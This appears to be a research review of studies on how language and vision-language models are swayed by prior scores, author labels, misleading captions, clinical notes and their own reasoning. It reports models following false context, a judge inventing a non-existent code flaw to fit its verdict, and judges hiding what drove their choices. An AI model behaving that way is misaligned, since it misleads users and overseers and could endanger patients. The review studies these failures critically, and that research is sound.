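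An LLM judge, a language model that grades other work, often receives an earlier judge's score for the same piece. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how that score affects the new one. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts included five each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering.

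The judges received each text with no history, with a note that it was a revision, or with that note plus an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier scores at random from below the pass mark, so the scores carried no information about quality. The judges were not told this. Each model scored each text 100 times per condition at each of four randomness settings, which makes the averages for these texts precise. With only 20 texts, however, the results may not generalise widely.

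With the full history, seven of the eight models gave reliably lower scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop, at 0.71 points, followed by GPT-4.1 at 0.41, while scores from two of the Llama models changed by less than 0.03. Cohen's d, which divides the shift by the spread of the scores, ranged from 0.02 to 0.71. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 for GPT-4.1. The effect was weakest in code review, averaging 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for the other three kinds of task.

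If a judge treated the earlier score as evidence about quality, an earlier score of 1.0 should lower its new score more than an earlier score of 3.9 would. On one piece of creative writing, the size of the earlier score made almost no difference to GPT-4.1's scores, which averaged 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the revision note and about 4.36 with the full history. On a summarisation text, lower earlier scores did lead to lower new ones. The full history also added an attempt number, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the earlier score itself.

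The researchers tried two remedies on that summarisation text, again with GPT-4.1. Asking the judge for a step-by-step analysis before scoring increased the drop from 0.43 points to 0.63. With a warning to disregard earlier scores and revision history, the drop was 0.46. The new score then no longer depended on how low the earlier one was, but the judge still marked the text down for having a history.

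They also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messaging campaigns that people had already checked against a compliance policy. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when given no earlier label and 11.3% when given the classifier's wrong one. For the other 219, the researchers supplied a wrong label themselves, and accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. The warning worked better here, keeping accuracy at 74.4% with or without the wrong label. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy started lower and still fell, from 68.0% to 62.6%. Kapetanovic and colleagues make only one general recommendation from these mixed results, which is to leave out an irrelevant score because doing so avoids the problem altogether.

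### Obeyed as an instruction or believed as evidence

In the experiment with five framings, the reassurance came from the person setting the task, as part of the prompt that asked for the review, whereas a code description comes from the programmer whose work is under review. If a user tells a model that a file contains no flaw of a certain type, the model may take this as a fact about the file or as a hint about what answer the user wants, and either interpretation would lower the number of flags.

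Task framing had the largest average effect in the study by Shahriar and colleagues, but it need not involve any belief about the code. The sentence about avoiding delays lowered flags on flawed C and C++ code by 25 percentage points on average, although it contains no claim about whether the code is safe. It implies that false alarms do harm, and a sensible reviewer who learns this should flag fewer borderline cases. The other wording asked models either to verify that code follows security guidelines or to identify violations, which are arguably different tasks. None of these wordings gives a model information about the code that it could use to explain a flaw away.

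An author's reputation and an earlier verdict are closer to evidence. Shahriar and colleagues argue that the models misuse them, because closer inspection of sound code should not produce more false alarms, and an author's good reputation does not remove a flaw. The second point is true, but a good reputation can still make a flaw less likely. By Bayes' rule, lower prior odds of a flaw should make an uncertain reviewer less ready to flag both flawed and fixed code, and the researchers found this pattern. Showing that the models gave reputation too much weight would require knowing how much less often respected authors write flawed code, and the prompts did not include that figure.

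Laubrock's experiments, on a different question, did give a standard for how much weight background information should get. Six open-weight models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect, judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and some prompts stated how common AI texts were. If the stated rate changes, the log-odds of the answer should change by the same amount as the log-odds of the rate. Laubrock compared models after initial training with versions trained further as assistants. The initial versions changed their answers too little, and most of the assistants changed theirs too much. Excessive weight on background information can therefore be measured, at least when the prompt determines the correct amount.

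Varying how trustworthy a claim looks is another way to separate belief from obedience. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, multiple-choice questions with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted that answer more often when the prompt gave the claim's source a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer also made little difference. These results are hard to explain as mere compliance with the user.

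Models that resist unsupported claims may simply be harder to persuade in general. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, even though the suggestion was correct on half the questions. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) compares bare pressure from a user with real evidence, and presents that evidence both as a reference note and as the user's own claim. This design could help with code too.

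### The reasons that models give

In most of these experiments, the models' written reasons show very little about how they might have used a description to reinterpret a flaw. Shahriar and colleagues limited explanations to ten words and told the models not to write out their thinking. They also required the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not have shaped the verdict unless a model had reasoned privately first.

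Even those short explanations contain inventions. When the prompt said a security expert had written the code, GPT-5.2 flagged nine flawed pieces that it had called safe both under neutral wording and when the author was described as junior. It identified the real flaw in two, was partly right in another two and was clearly wrong in five. One piece of code could crash if its input contained duplicate names, but GPT-5.2 reported a memory problem that did not exist. It had apparently become more inclined to flag the code, though the code had not changed, and then supplied a reason. This is the reverse of explaining away an anomaly, because the model invented one to fit its verdict.

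Other judges changed their verdicts without mentioning the context. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six older models to choose the better of two texts, labelled one as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and then swapped the labels. On answers to factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first text 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 than when it was labelled 1950, and none of its explanations mentioned the dates. The difference for Qwen3-235B was 32 points, but it mentioned the dates 57% of the time.

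The clearest example of a model using a label to justify a different judgement comes from a study of opinions. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements while varying the supposed author. DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It reasoned that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, and rejected the statement for failing to do so. Germani and Spitale chose this example as an illustration, and the average effect was far smaller. Across all topics, attributing statements to a person from China lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by about 6 percentage points.

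## Does text change what a model reports from an image?

Most models in the code experiments could barely tell flawed files from fixed ones, so a changed verdict seldom meant that a model had given up a correct finding. Experiments with images can avoid this problem by keeping only the questions that a vision-language model answers correctly from the picture alone. Researchers then add text that implies a different answer, and record how often the model's answer changes and what it changes to.

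Looking at what the answers change to helps to show whether the model is following the text or the text is just making it less accurate. Suppose 40 answers about chest X-rays change after a note wrongly suggests pneumonia, and 35 of them become "pneumonia". The model is probably following the note, because with 12 labels to choose from, a wrong answer picked at random would match the note only about 9% of the time.

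### Everyday images

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, made an early measurement of this kind on ten models. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote one description that supported the right answer and another that supported a wrong one. The prompt warned the tested models that the text might contain errors. When a model gave different answers from the image alone and the text alone, the researchers measured how often its answer from both together matched the text-only one. They excluded answers that matched neither.

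When given misleading text about everyday photographs, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a small open model, followed the text 86% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude Sonnet. Claude Sonnet's accuracy did not fall. Deng and colleagues call the pattern "blind faith in text", but even in 2025 the phrase fit some models much better than others. Training LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 extra examples raised its accuracy with misleading text from 29% to 71%, but lowered its accuracy with helpful text from 92% to 88%.

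Models can also favour the image over the text. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired pictures with false captions, such as a dog captioned "A photo of a cat", and asked four small models to report either the picture or the caption. Two of them, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, often reported the picture when asked about the caption. Most wrong answers gave the label from the other source.

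*Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 920 questions that every model had already answered correctly from the image. After one message in favour of a wrong answer, average accuracy fell to 52%, with GPT-4o-mini lowest at 16% and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 85%. Some messages merely insisted on the wrong answer, while others supported it with invented visual details, such as a claim that a flying bird was perching with folded wings.

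GPT-4o kept 26% of its correct answers when the message merely insisted and 80% when it made a logical argument. Qwen-VL-2.5-7B kept 82% under insistence and 43% under logical argument. Insistence adds no evidence about the picture, so GPT-4o's flips look more like compliance with the user. Qwen may have accepted the message's account of the image, but the researchers had turned off the models' reasoning, so there is no record of how it reached its answers.

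Newer models still move towards false text. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited the signs in street photographs and asked 20 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, where each photograph was taken. The text was therefore part of the image, not a separate input. A place name from another continent increased the average error by 1,577 km compared with the same scene with its text removed. Unrelated text increased it by 959 km, which suggests that much of the increase came from general confusion. However, the unrelated text was in a different language or script, which is itself a clue to another country.

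When the false place could be located on a map, 6.5% to 20.1% of guesses landed within 50 km of it, depending on the model. Every model's guesses moved closer to the false place on average, but only 45% to 61% of individual guesses did, so a minority of large jumps accounts for much of the average. All 20 models did worse when the researchers removed the original text, so ignoring signs would also have made them less accurate.

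The results also depend on which model writes the false text. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 answered 8% of questions about strange scenes correctly when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the text, and 68% on a smaller set when GPT-4o wrote it. False text even seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 52% with it and 9% from the image alone, although the two prompts differed in other ways.

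### Chest X-rays with misleading context

*MC-CXR* applies the directional test to medicine. For each of its 240 X-rays, a radiologist rewrote three kinds of text to imply one plausible but wrong label: the clinical indication (the doctor's reason for ordering the scan), the report on an earlier scan, and a preliminary note on the current one. The misleading images were an X-ray from another patient, for whom that label was correct, and the current X-ray with an arrow pointing away from the problem. Each kind of text and image also had a reliable version.

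The ten models were five general open models, two open models trained for medicine, and Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table shows averages across the ten models, counting only X-rays that a model had labelled correctly from the image alone.

| Added context | Answers that flip when it is misleading | Answers that flip when it is reliable | Flips to the implied label when it is misleading |
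|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 78.1% | 13.3% | 85.3% |
| Earlier report | 60.9% | 28.1% | 64.7% |
| Clinical indication | 45.6% | 31.3% | 64.2% |
| Earlier X-ray | 35.7% | 29.2% | 18.0% |
| Arrow on the image | 61.7% | 42.4% | 16.5% |

A misleading indication flipped 45.6% of answers, but a genuine one flipped 31.3%, so the false content may account for only about 14 percentage points. Genuine indications and earlier reports do not always imply the current finding, which could explain some of the flips they caused. For preliminary notes, the gap between misleading and reliable versions is 65 points, and the model almost always switched to the note's label. This was also true of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, for which 84% to 88% of flips were to that label. Claude and Gemini followed misleading indications less closely than most of the other models, at 44% and 33%.

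Across all flips, 74.6% of those caused by misleading text went to the implied label, compared with 17.6% of those caused by misleading images. This is strong evidence that what the text said influenced the models' answers. It is weaker evidence that they give more weight to text than to images, because a model has to interpret an X-ray before the X-ray can mislead it. These models labelled only 8% to 36% of the X-rays correctly on their own, so they may often have failed to identify what the other patient's scan implied, and an arrow doesn't name a label at all. Nobody checked whether the models could recover the implied label from the misleading images alone.

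Low accuracy also makes the flipped answers harder to interpret. Llama 3.2 was right on 20 of the 240 X-rays, as expected from random guessing among 12 labels. Some of the answers that flipped were therefore lucky guesses, and it is reasonable for a model that is guessing to follow a note. Excluding models with an accuracy below 20% left the gap between text and images almost unchanged, at 56 points, but this does not remove the remaining models' lucky guesses.

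The models replied with a single letter, so the results don't show whether they overrode the image or reinterpreted it to fit the note. The size of the effect depends on the instructions. In a follow-up with GPT-5.5, misleading notes flipped 77% of answers under the original prompt and 75% under a prompt that described the image as the primary evidence. An instruction to prefer the image in a conflict lowered the rate to 41%. The researchers did not repeat the test with reliable notes, so this instruction may also have made GPT-5.5 ignore good ones.

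### The value of a clinical history

A clinical history is evidence, and radiologists read scans better with it. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, three radiologists read CT scans from 84 patients, first without clinical information and three months later with it. Their accuracy in detecting primary tumours rose from 77% to 87%. *Radiology reporting* describes an older experiment with plain X-rays that found a smaller rise, from 77% to 80%. A model that never changed its answer in response to a history would have a perfect flip rate of zero but would miss this benefit.

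The models in *MC-CXR* had even more to gain from following the text. On average they labelled 24% of the X-rays correctly from the image alone, 66% with a reliable preliminary note and 9% with a misleading one. At those rates, notes improve accuracy if more than about a quarter of them are reliable. The reliable notes came from the radiologist's report on the same X-ray, so they were unusually informative. Still, a model that reads X-rays this badly may be right to follow a note in most hospitals, even though it will then fail on the misleading half of the benchmark.

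People follow wrong advice as well. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Someone who can read the image well needs the suggestion less, and the same should hold for a model.

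### Reports swapped between patients

*On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) created a conflict another way, by pairing one patient's chest X-ray or eye scan with the report of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis. When the reports were swapped, several of the six open models tested performed well below chance, often with high confidence. Swapping the images had little effect.

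In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whether each of 1,000 chest X-rays was normal or abnormal. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time when the image and report matched, but only 18% of the time when the report came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. When the researchers swapped the image instead, GPT-5 still gave the answer that fitted the report 82% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's results were almost identical. The researchers also report that 62% of GPT-5's correct decisions flipped when the report changed, but for accuracy to fall from 83% to 18%, at least 78% of them must have flipped.

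The report was much better evidence than the image, so even a model that used both might produce figures that look as if it never consulted the image. GPT-5 scored 83% from the report alone and 67% from the image alone, partly because the correct labels came from software that reads radiology reports. Under the signal detection model used for the code experiments, and assuming that the two inputs provide independent evidence of those strengths, an ideal reader would score about 85% on matching pairs and only about 25% after the reports were swapped.

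GPT-5 scored 18% where an ideal reader would have scored about 25%, so it probably gave the image too little weight. Even correct reasoning, however, would produce most of the drop in its score when a normally reliable report belongs to the wrong patient. The swap shows which input a model relies on, but it cannot by itself show that the model relies on it too much.

Restrepo and colleagues also tested whether models can disregard a patient's irrelevant history by adding up to five invented reports, such as a brain MRI and a knee X-ray. With all five, accuracy fell from 79% to 66% for LLaVA 1.5 and from 85% to 71% for MedGemma 1.5, a medical model. GPT-5 fell only from 86% to 84%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 86% to 85%. GPT-5 had written the reports to be normal when the current X-ray was abnormal, and vice versa. One of the five described an earlier chest X-ray, which is relevant history, so a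 drop could come partly from a reasonable response to that report. The small drops for the two strongest models suggest that they do not simply follow any text they receive.

### Measuring over-reliance

Flip rates cannot distinguish over-reliance on text from proper use of it, even when every flip goes in the direction the text implies, because a model that rightly relies on a good report will also shift its answer towards it. Comparing reliable with misleading text shows whether a model can tell them apart, but a model that interprets images poorly may be unable to. A test of over-reliance also has to measure how strongly each input influences the model on its own.

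Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, built such a test from everyday photographs and short documents containing false claims. They measured the log-odds that a model assigned to the document's answer over the image's answer, with both inputs, with each one alone and with neither. If the two inputs are independent given the answer, Bayes' rule requires:

L(image and text) − L(neither) = [L(image) − L(neither)] + [L(text) − L(neither)]

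L stands for the log-odds. The researchers then estimated the weight each model gave to each of the two terms on the right. Both weights should be 1. LLaVA-1.6 gave the image a weight of 0.63 and the text 0.78. Suppose a photograph alone favours "red" by 2.2 and a document alone favours "blue" by 2.0. Adding them correctly leaves "red" ahead by 0.2. With LLaVA-1.6's weights, the photograph contributes about 1.39 and the document 1.56, so "blue" is ahead.

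Relative to the image, the two LLaVA models gave the text 23% and 32% too much weight. Qwen2-VL was nearly balanced, and InternVL3 gave the text about a third too little weight. Yet InternVL3 adopted the false document's answer on 35% of the questions that it had answered correctly with a true document. A model can often switch to a false document's answer even when it gives text too little weight, if the text is strong evidence.

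This standard is relative to each model's own reading of the separate inputs, so a model that wrongly treats every document as nearly certain could still pass by combining the evidence consistently. The simple sum explained only 35% to 56% of the variation in the models' answers, so the weights only roughly describe how the models behave.

The same study shows a weakness in the directional test. Its questions come in pairs, such as a red bus with a document calling it blue and a blue bus with a document calling it red. A model that answers "blue" both times is biased towards that answer, though it might appear to follow the text on the first question and the image on the second. Between 28% and 41% of pairs showed this pattern. *MC-CXR* reduces the problem by starting from questions that the model answers correctly without any text.

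The weights cannot be calculated for Gemini 3.8 Flash because its interface does not provide the model's probabilities. On 500 of the questions, the model's accuracy fell from 97% with a true document to 60% with a false one, and 34% of its answers followed the false text. These results show that a recent model is still susceptible to false text, but not whether it gave the document too much weight.

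A more direct approach is to ask the model whether the text is true. In *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), 13 models correctly rejected false descriptions of images 85% of the time when asked about them separately. When a description they had rejected was in the prompt for a task, they still got the task wrong 28% of the time. Telling the models to look at the image first reduced this to 20%, which suggests that they had not been using everything they could see. Some of the errors may have been unrelated to the description, because the error rate counts every wrong answer, not just those the description implied.

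## What happens inside a model when image and expectation disagree?

When a model's answer contradicts a picture, the model may have failed to detect the evidence in the picture, or it may have detected the evidence but given something else more weight. Researchers can test which happened by inspecting and changing the internal workings of open models. In most of these experiments, the picture conflicts with what the model learned to expect in training rather than with misleading text.

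### An eagle in place of a parrot

In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested eleven open models on odd pictures, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder. The model receives the picture and completes a sentence about what sits on the shoulder. Without the picture, the likely answer is "parrot". Most of the results use 500 pictures with matching sentences from *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). A picture counted for a given model only if the model chose the expected answer from the sentence alone, which left about 400 pictures per model.

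The main measurement is the margin, which is the model's score for "eagle", the word that matches the image, minus its score for "parrot", the word that matches the expectation. A language model gives every possible next word such a score, called a logit, and the difference between two logits is the log-odds of one word against the other. At a margin of 0 the two words are equally likely, at 2 "eagle" is about seven times as likely as "parrot", and below 0 "parrot" is more likely. With clear pictures, the word that matched the image was the more likely one between 64% and 82% of the time, depending on the model.

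The researchers then blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted this rule to each model's answers:

logit P(image wins) = a log(clarity) − b(prior strength) + c

The left side is the log-odds that the model's answer follows the image. Clarity is 1 for an untouched picture and falls towards 0 as blur or noise increases, so its logarithm is 0 for a clear picture and negative for a degraded one. Prior strength is how strongly the model favours the expected answer without a picture, relative to the average across the set. The weights a and b measure how much each factor affects the log-odds, and c is the log-odds for a clear picture with average prior strength.

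For LLaVA-1.5, a is 0.31 and b is 0.22. The heaviest blur cuts clarity to 1/65, which multiplies the odds that the model follows the image by about 0.27. The model follows the image for 73% of clear pictures, so the rule predicts about 43% under that blur. The measured figure was 36%. Strengthening the expectation by one logit has a much smaller effect, lowering the rate for clear pictures from 73% to about 69%.

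Both weights were reliably positive in ten of the eleven models. In Gemma-3, the weight on prior strength was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The two factors seem to act independently, since a term that let the effect of blur depend on the strength of the expectation did not improve the predictions. Three of the models shrink every picture to 224 or 336 pixels, which removes most of the blur from a full-size image, so clarity hardly mattered in those models until the researchers applied the blur after the shrinking.

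The rule predicts little about any single picture. It explained only 3% to 10% of the deviance, a measure of how far predictions fall short of what happened, on pictures left out of the fitting. If given one case where the image prevailed and one where it didn't, the rule would rank them correctly 60% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual outcomes must depend mostly on something else, perhaps how recognisable the odd object is.

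Both effects go in the direction Bayes' rule requires, because a reader should rely more on expectation when the picture is blurred or the expectation is strong. Vankadaru and DuTell did not test whether the models give expectation the right amount of weight, but one of their checks is relevant. If every picture supplied the same amount of evidence, each extra logit of expectation should lower the final margin by one logit. The measured drop was between 0.57 and 0.88, and reliably below 1 in seven of ten models. These models therefore show no general tendency to overweight their expectations, although the pictures that contradict the strongest expectations may also be the most striking, which would also make the drop smaller.

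In three LLaVA models, the researchers changed the expectation by adding words before the sentence. The answers moved in the predicted direction, but the effect was 1.7 to 3 times as large as the comparison between pictures implied. Words that named an answer influenced the model beyond changing how likely each answer seemed in advance.

### Making the object easier to see

The picture's influence comes mostly from the odd object. In ten models, blurring only the object lowered the margin by 0.6 to 1.9 logits. Greying out an equal area elsewhere changed the margin by at most 0.13. Restoring only the object in a heavily blurred picture made the image win 10 to 35 percentage points more often in all nine models tested.

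The researchers had predicted that sharpening an already clear object or raising its contrast would make models give more answers based on the image rather than on expectation, but the prediction failed in all nine models. Cropping the picture to the object made answers based on the image less common in eight of them. If the models were missing the eagle because it was hard to see, at least some of these changes should have helped.

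### Where the evidence reaches the answer

Most of these models split the picture and the text into small pieces and give each piece a position in a sequence. Every position has an internal state, a list of numbers that the model updates layer by layer. Components called attention heads carry information from one position to another. The model produces its answer from the last position, so attention heads have to bring evidence about the eagle there from the positions that hold the picture.

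Vankadaru and DuTell used activation patching to trace this path. They ran a model on a picture and on a grey copy of it. The grey copy weakens the evidence for the odd object and lowers the margin. They then ran the model on the original again, but replaced some of its internal states with those from the grey run. If the margin dropped as much as it had with the grey copy, the evidence must have been in the replaced states.

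In LLaVA-1.5, overwriting the picture's positions in the first eighth of the layers reproduced the whole drop, while overwriting the answer position there reproduced none of it. In the sixth eighth, the picture's positions reproduced 45% of the drop and the answer position 71%. In the last eighth, the figures were 7% and 98%. The answer position has to overtake the picture's positions at some point, because the evidence starts in the picture and ends in the answer. In all eleven models, this happened between 53% and 74% of the way through the layers.

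The researchers found no reliable difference in this depth between pictures that won and pictures that lost. Evidence from a losing object therefore reached the answer position and was outweighed there. But the analysis includes only pictures for which the grey copy shifted the margin by at least half a logit, so the models may have missed the object in some of the others. The crossing also happened at about the same depth when the picture and the expectation agreed, which suggests that conflicts have no special pathway.

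### Amplifying the attention heads

In each model, Vankadaru and DuTell used half of the pictures to pick the 20 attention heads that pushed hardest towards the image's answer, then tested those heads on the other half. In seven of the eight model designs, replacing the heads' output with its average reversed 4% to 25% of the answers that had followed the image, compared with at most 6.5% for random heads from the same layers. Gemma-3 needed a different method of choosing the heads.

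The researchers then tried to rescue pictures that had lost, by tripling how far each chosen head's output departed from its average.

| Model | Overridden pictures tested | Recovered with the chosen heads | Recovered with the best random set | Average change in margin (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | 61 | 32.8% | 6.6% | +1.30 |
| Llama-3.2 | 44 | 20.5% | 13.6% | +0.54 |
| Fuyu | 72 | 18.1% | 4.2% | +0.91 |
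| Gemma-3 | 38 | 15.8% | 7.9% | −0.38 |
| LFM2-VL | 48 | 14.6% | 6.2% | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 35 | 14.3% | 2.9% | +0.45 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57 | 14.0% | 3.5% | +0.10 |
| Idefics2 | 31 | 12.9% | 12.9% | +1.10 |
| InstructBLIP | 40 | 12.5% | 2.5% | +0.20 |

The change in margin suggests why amplification didn't recover most pictures. Tripling the heads' departures moved the margin towards the image's answer by at most 1.3 logits on average. When the expected answer won, its median lead ranged from 1.8 to 4.2 logits across these models, so a 1.3-logit shift could reverse only the smaller leads. The 20 heads also carry only part of the evidence, since removing them left about three-quarters or more of the image's wins intact. Amplification magnifies everything the heads contribute, including errors. In Gemma-3, the average margin moved further towards the expected answer, even though six of the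 38 pictures were recovered.

On a second set of conflicts, the chosen heads outperformed random ones in only five of the nine models, and amplifying them made the models stop following the image in 3% to 12% of the cases where they had previously followed it. Another intervention, tested on ordinary photographs, adjusted the internal states of three LLaVA models to counter the answer they gave without a picture. Accuracy rose by 3 to 14 percentage points where the photograph contradicted that answer and fell by 3 to 12 where it agreed. Like the reassuring descriptions in the code experiments, this intervention mostly shifted a threshold, here the one for contradicting an expectation.

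In LLaVA-NeXT, Ortu and colleagues increased the attention that 20 image-favouring heads gave to the picture and reduced the attention that 20 expectation-favouring heads gave to the text. Together, these changes cut the share of expected answers from 27% to 16%, a net correction of about two-fifths of the cases where expectation had overridden the picture. The opposite changes raised the share to 74%.

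They concluded that the image-favouring heads act specifically on conflicts, because reducing those heads' attention to the picture left accuracy unchanged on a standard test of which objects a picture contains. But Vankadaru and DuTell found that removing their chosen heads lowered the margin by similar amounts with and without a conflict. Without a conflict, the removal changed at most 5.5% of answers, so a test that counts correct answers could easily miss the effect. The heads probably do the same thing on every picture but determine the answer only when the margin is small.

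### A blue banana that the model calls yellow

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested whether models still encode what an image shows when their answers contradict it. They showed ten models everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, and compared the models' internal states with those for the same objects in their usual colour. If a model answers "yellow" because it failed to encode the blue, the two sets of states should differ less when it answers wrongly than when it answers correctly. The differences were similar in size. The average for right answers, divided by the average for wrong ones, ranged from 0.81 to 1.20 across the models.

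The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the visual detail from the model's internal states. The probes did well after only a tenth of the layers, and their confidence was nearly the same whether the model later answered correctly or not. The strength of the encoding barely predicted which answers would be right, scoring 0.528, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

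This is good evidence that the models had registered the unusual colour. It is less clear that they could use this information, because a probe can detect information that later layers do not use. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may also have relied on features that accompany the colour change. As further evidence that the weighting is to blame, they report that the gap between the two answers' scores at the final layer strongly predicted each model's success rate. But they counted a success whenever the image's answer scored higher at that layer, so the two measures overlap almost by definition.

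Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' patching results seem to contradict those of Vankadaru and DuTell. Overwriting only the answer position with states from the yellow banana changed at most 1% of answers to "yellow", while overwriting every position changed between 60% and 84%. The likely explanation is that they patched each model at a single layer, probably one before much of the evidence had moved out of the picture's positions.

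They also tried to correct the errors by shifting the models' internal states towards those that unusual pictures produce. In the three models they tested, the better of two methods raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points. It corrected 15% to 32% of the wrong answers but made a few right ones wrong. Amplifying the heads had achieved a similar result. The figures for shifting the internal states are from the best of five layers, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

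### When the picture is the distraction

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of recoloured picture to study the opposite error. They showed models a blue strawberry, for example, and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. The five models were right 92% to 96% of the time with normal pictures but only 18% to 56% of the time with recoloured ones, because they often gave the colour in the picture instead.

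The researchers then removed a group of heads, fewer than 5% of the total. This changed between 68% and 96% of the correct answers about the usual colour, but only between 0.8% and 7.5% of answers about the colour in the picture. They concluded that models answer from the image by default and need these heads to answer from knowledge instead.

Lietzow and colleagues analysed only pictures for which the model had answered both questions correctly. This excludes every case where it mistook the usual colour for the visible one, such as calling a blue banana yellow, so their conclusion may not apply to those errors. The heads they found may mainly help the model follow a question about what is usual. They acknowledge that the asymmetry could partly reflect how the models handle the two questions. When they chose heads by varying the picture and keeping the question fixed, removing those heads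 changed between 2% and 41% of answers about the visible colour, so in some models reporting what is visible also depends on particular heads.

### Short answers and small models

All these experiments study how a model weighs conflicting signals and when one overrides the other. The model gives a word or short phrase, and the researchers measure which of two answers it favours. A model that rationalised would also explain the eagle as a parrot with unusual markings, much as the model in the newspaper example took the newspaper to be the magazine it was asked about. Such explanations might begin with an outweighed signal, but the researchers recorded none. To test this, they would need to repeat the interventions while a model writes an explanation, then check whether the explanation changes along with the answer.

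Most studies of models' internals also use small models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger versions tend to follow the image more often. In the study by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, when the colour in the image conflicted with the expected one, the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL2 gave the colour in the image 58% of the time, and the 26-billion version did so 87% of the time. The largest model they tested, with 72 billion parameters, still gave the expected colour 4% to 8% of the time, depending on how they counted, and its internal states represented the unusual colour in those cases too.

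Vankadaru and DuTell also tested three recent commercial models. With clear pictures, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers followed the image 90% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5's 92% and Gemini 4 Argon's 95%, excluding the roughly one-tenth of replies that matched neither answer. Under the heaviest blur, the figures fell to 76%, 84% and 91%. Image clarity affected all three models' answers, but prior strength had a reliable effect only on GPT-6.1 Sol's. These models seldom override a clear picture, and outside researchers cannot inspect their internal states to find out what happens when they do.

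## Do models check their own reasoning against the evidence?

In the experiments on models' internals, the models answered in a word or two. Many current models write a long chain of thought first, and everything they have written stays in the context as they continue. That text becomes another input, which can conflict with the evidence just as a caption or a report can. If a model writes in its first sentence that a cap is red when the picture shows a black one, the picture is still in the context, and the model could look again before answering.

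The sentence about the cap deserves very little weight because it is only a reading of the picture and contains nothing that the picture lacks. A reader who can see the cap clearly should ignore it. The sentence is more useful when the picture is hard to make out, because two readings can be better than one if they don't make the same mistakes.

### A false sentence at the start of the reasoning

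Lyu and colleagues measured how much weight such a sentence gets in ten open vision-language models. They used 1,000 questions about everyday photographs, 1,000 about charts and 1,000 maths problems printed as page images. Each chain of thought began with a prefilled sentence that was true, false or neutral. A false one might state that a tennis player's shorts are blue when they are black, which implies a particular wrong answer. The neutral one was only a promise to examine the image carefully. For each model, the analysis covers only the items it answered correctly both unaided and after a true statement.

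| Items | Correct after the neutral sentence | Correct after the false sentence | Gave the answer the false sentence implied | Correct after the false sentence, with the evidence as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scenes | 94% | 50% | 46% | 86% |
| Charts | 96% | 69% | 20% | 79% |
| Maths problems | 94% | 78% | 14% | 87% |

On natural scenes, when models answered wrongly after a false sentence, they almost always gave the answer the sentence implied, so they were following the sentence. Gemma-4-26B still answered 84% of these questions correctly, while ERNIE-4.5-VL answered only 16% correctly. Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rose from 14% for the model with 2 billion parameters to 50% for the one with 35 billion, but barely changed between 4 and 9 billion.

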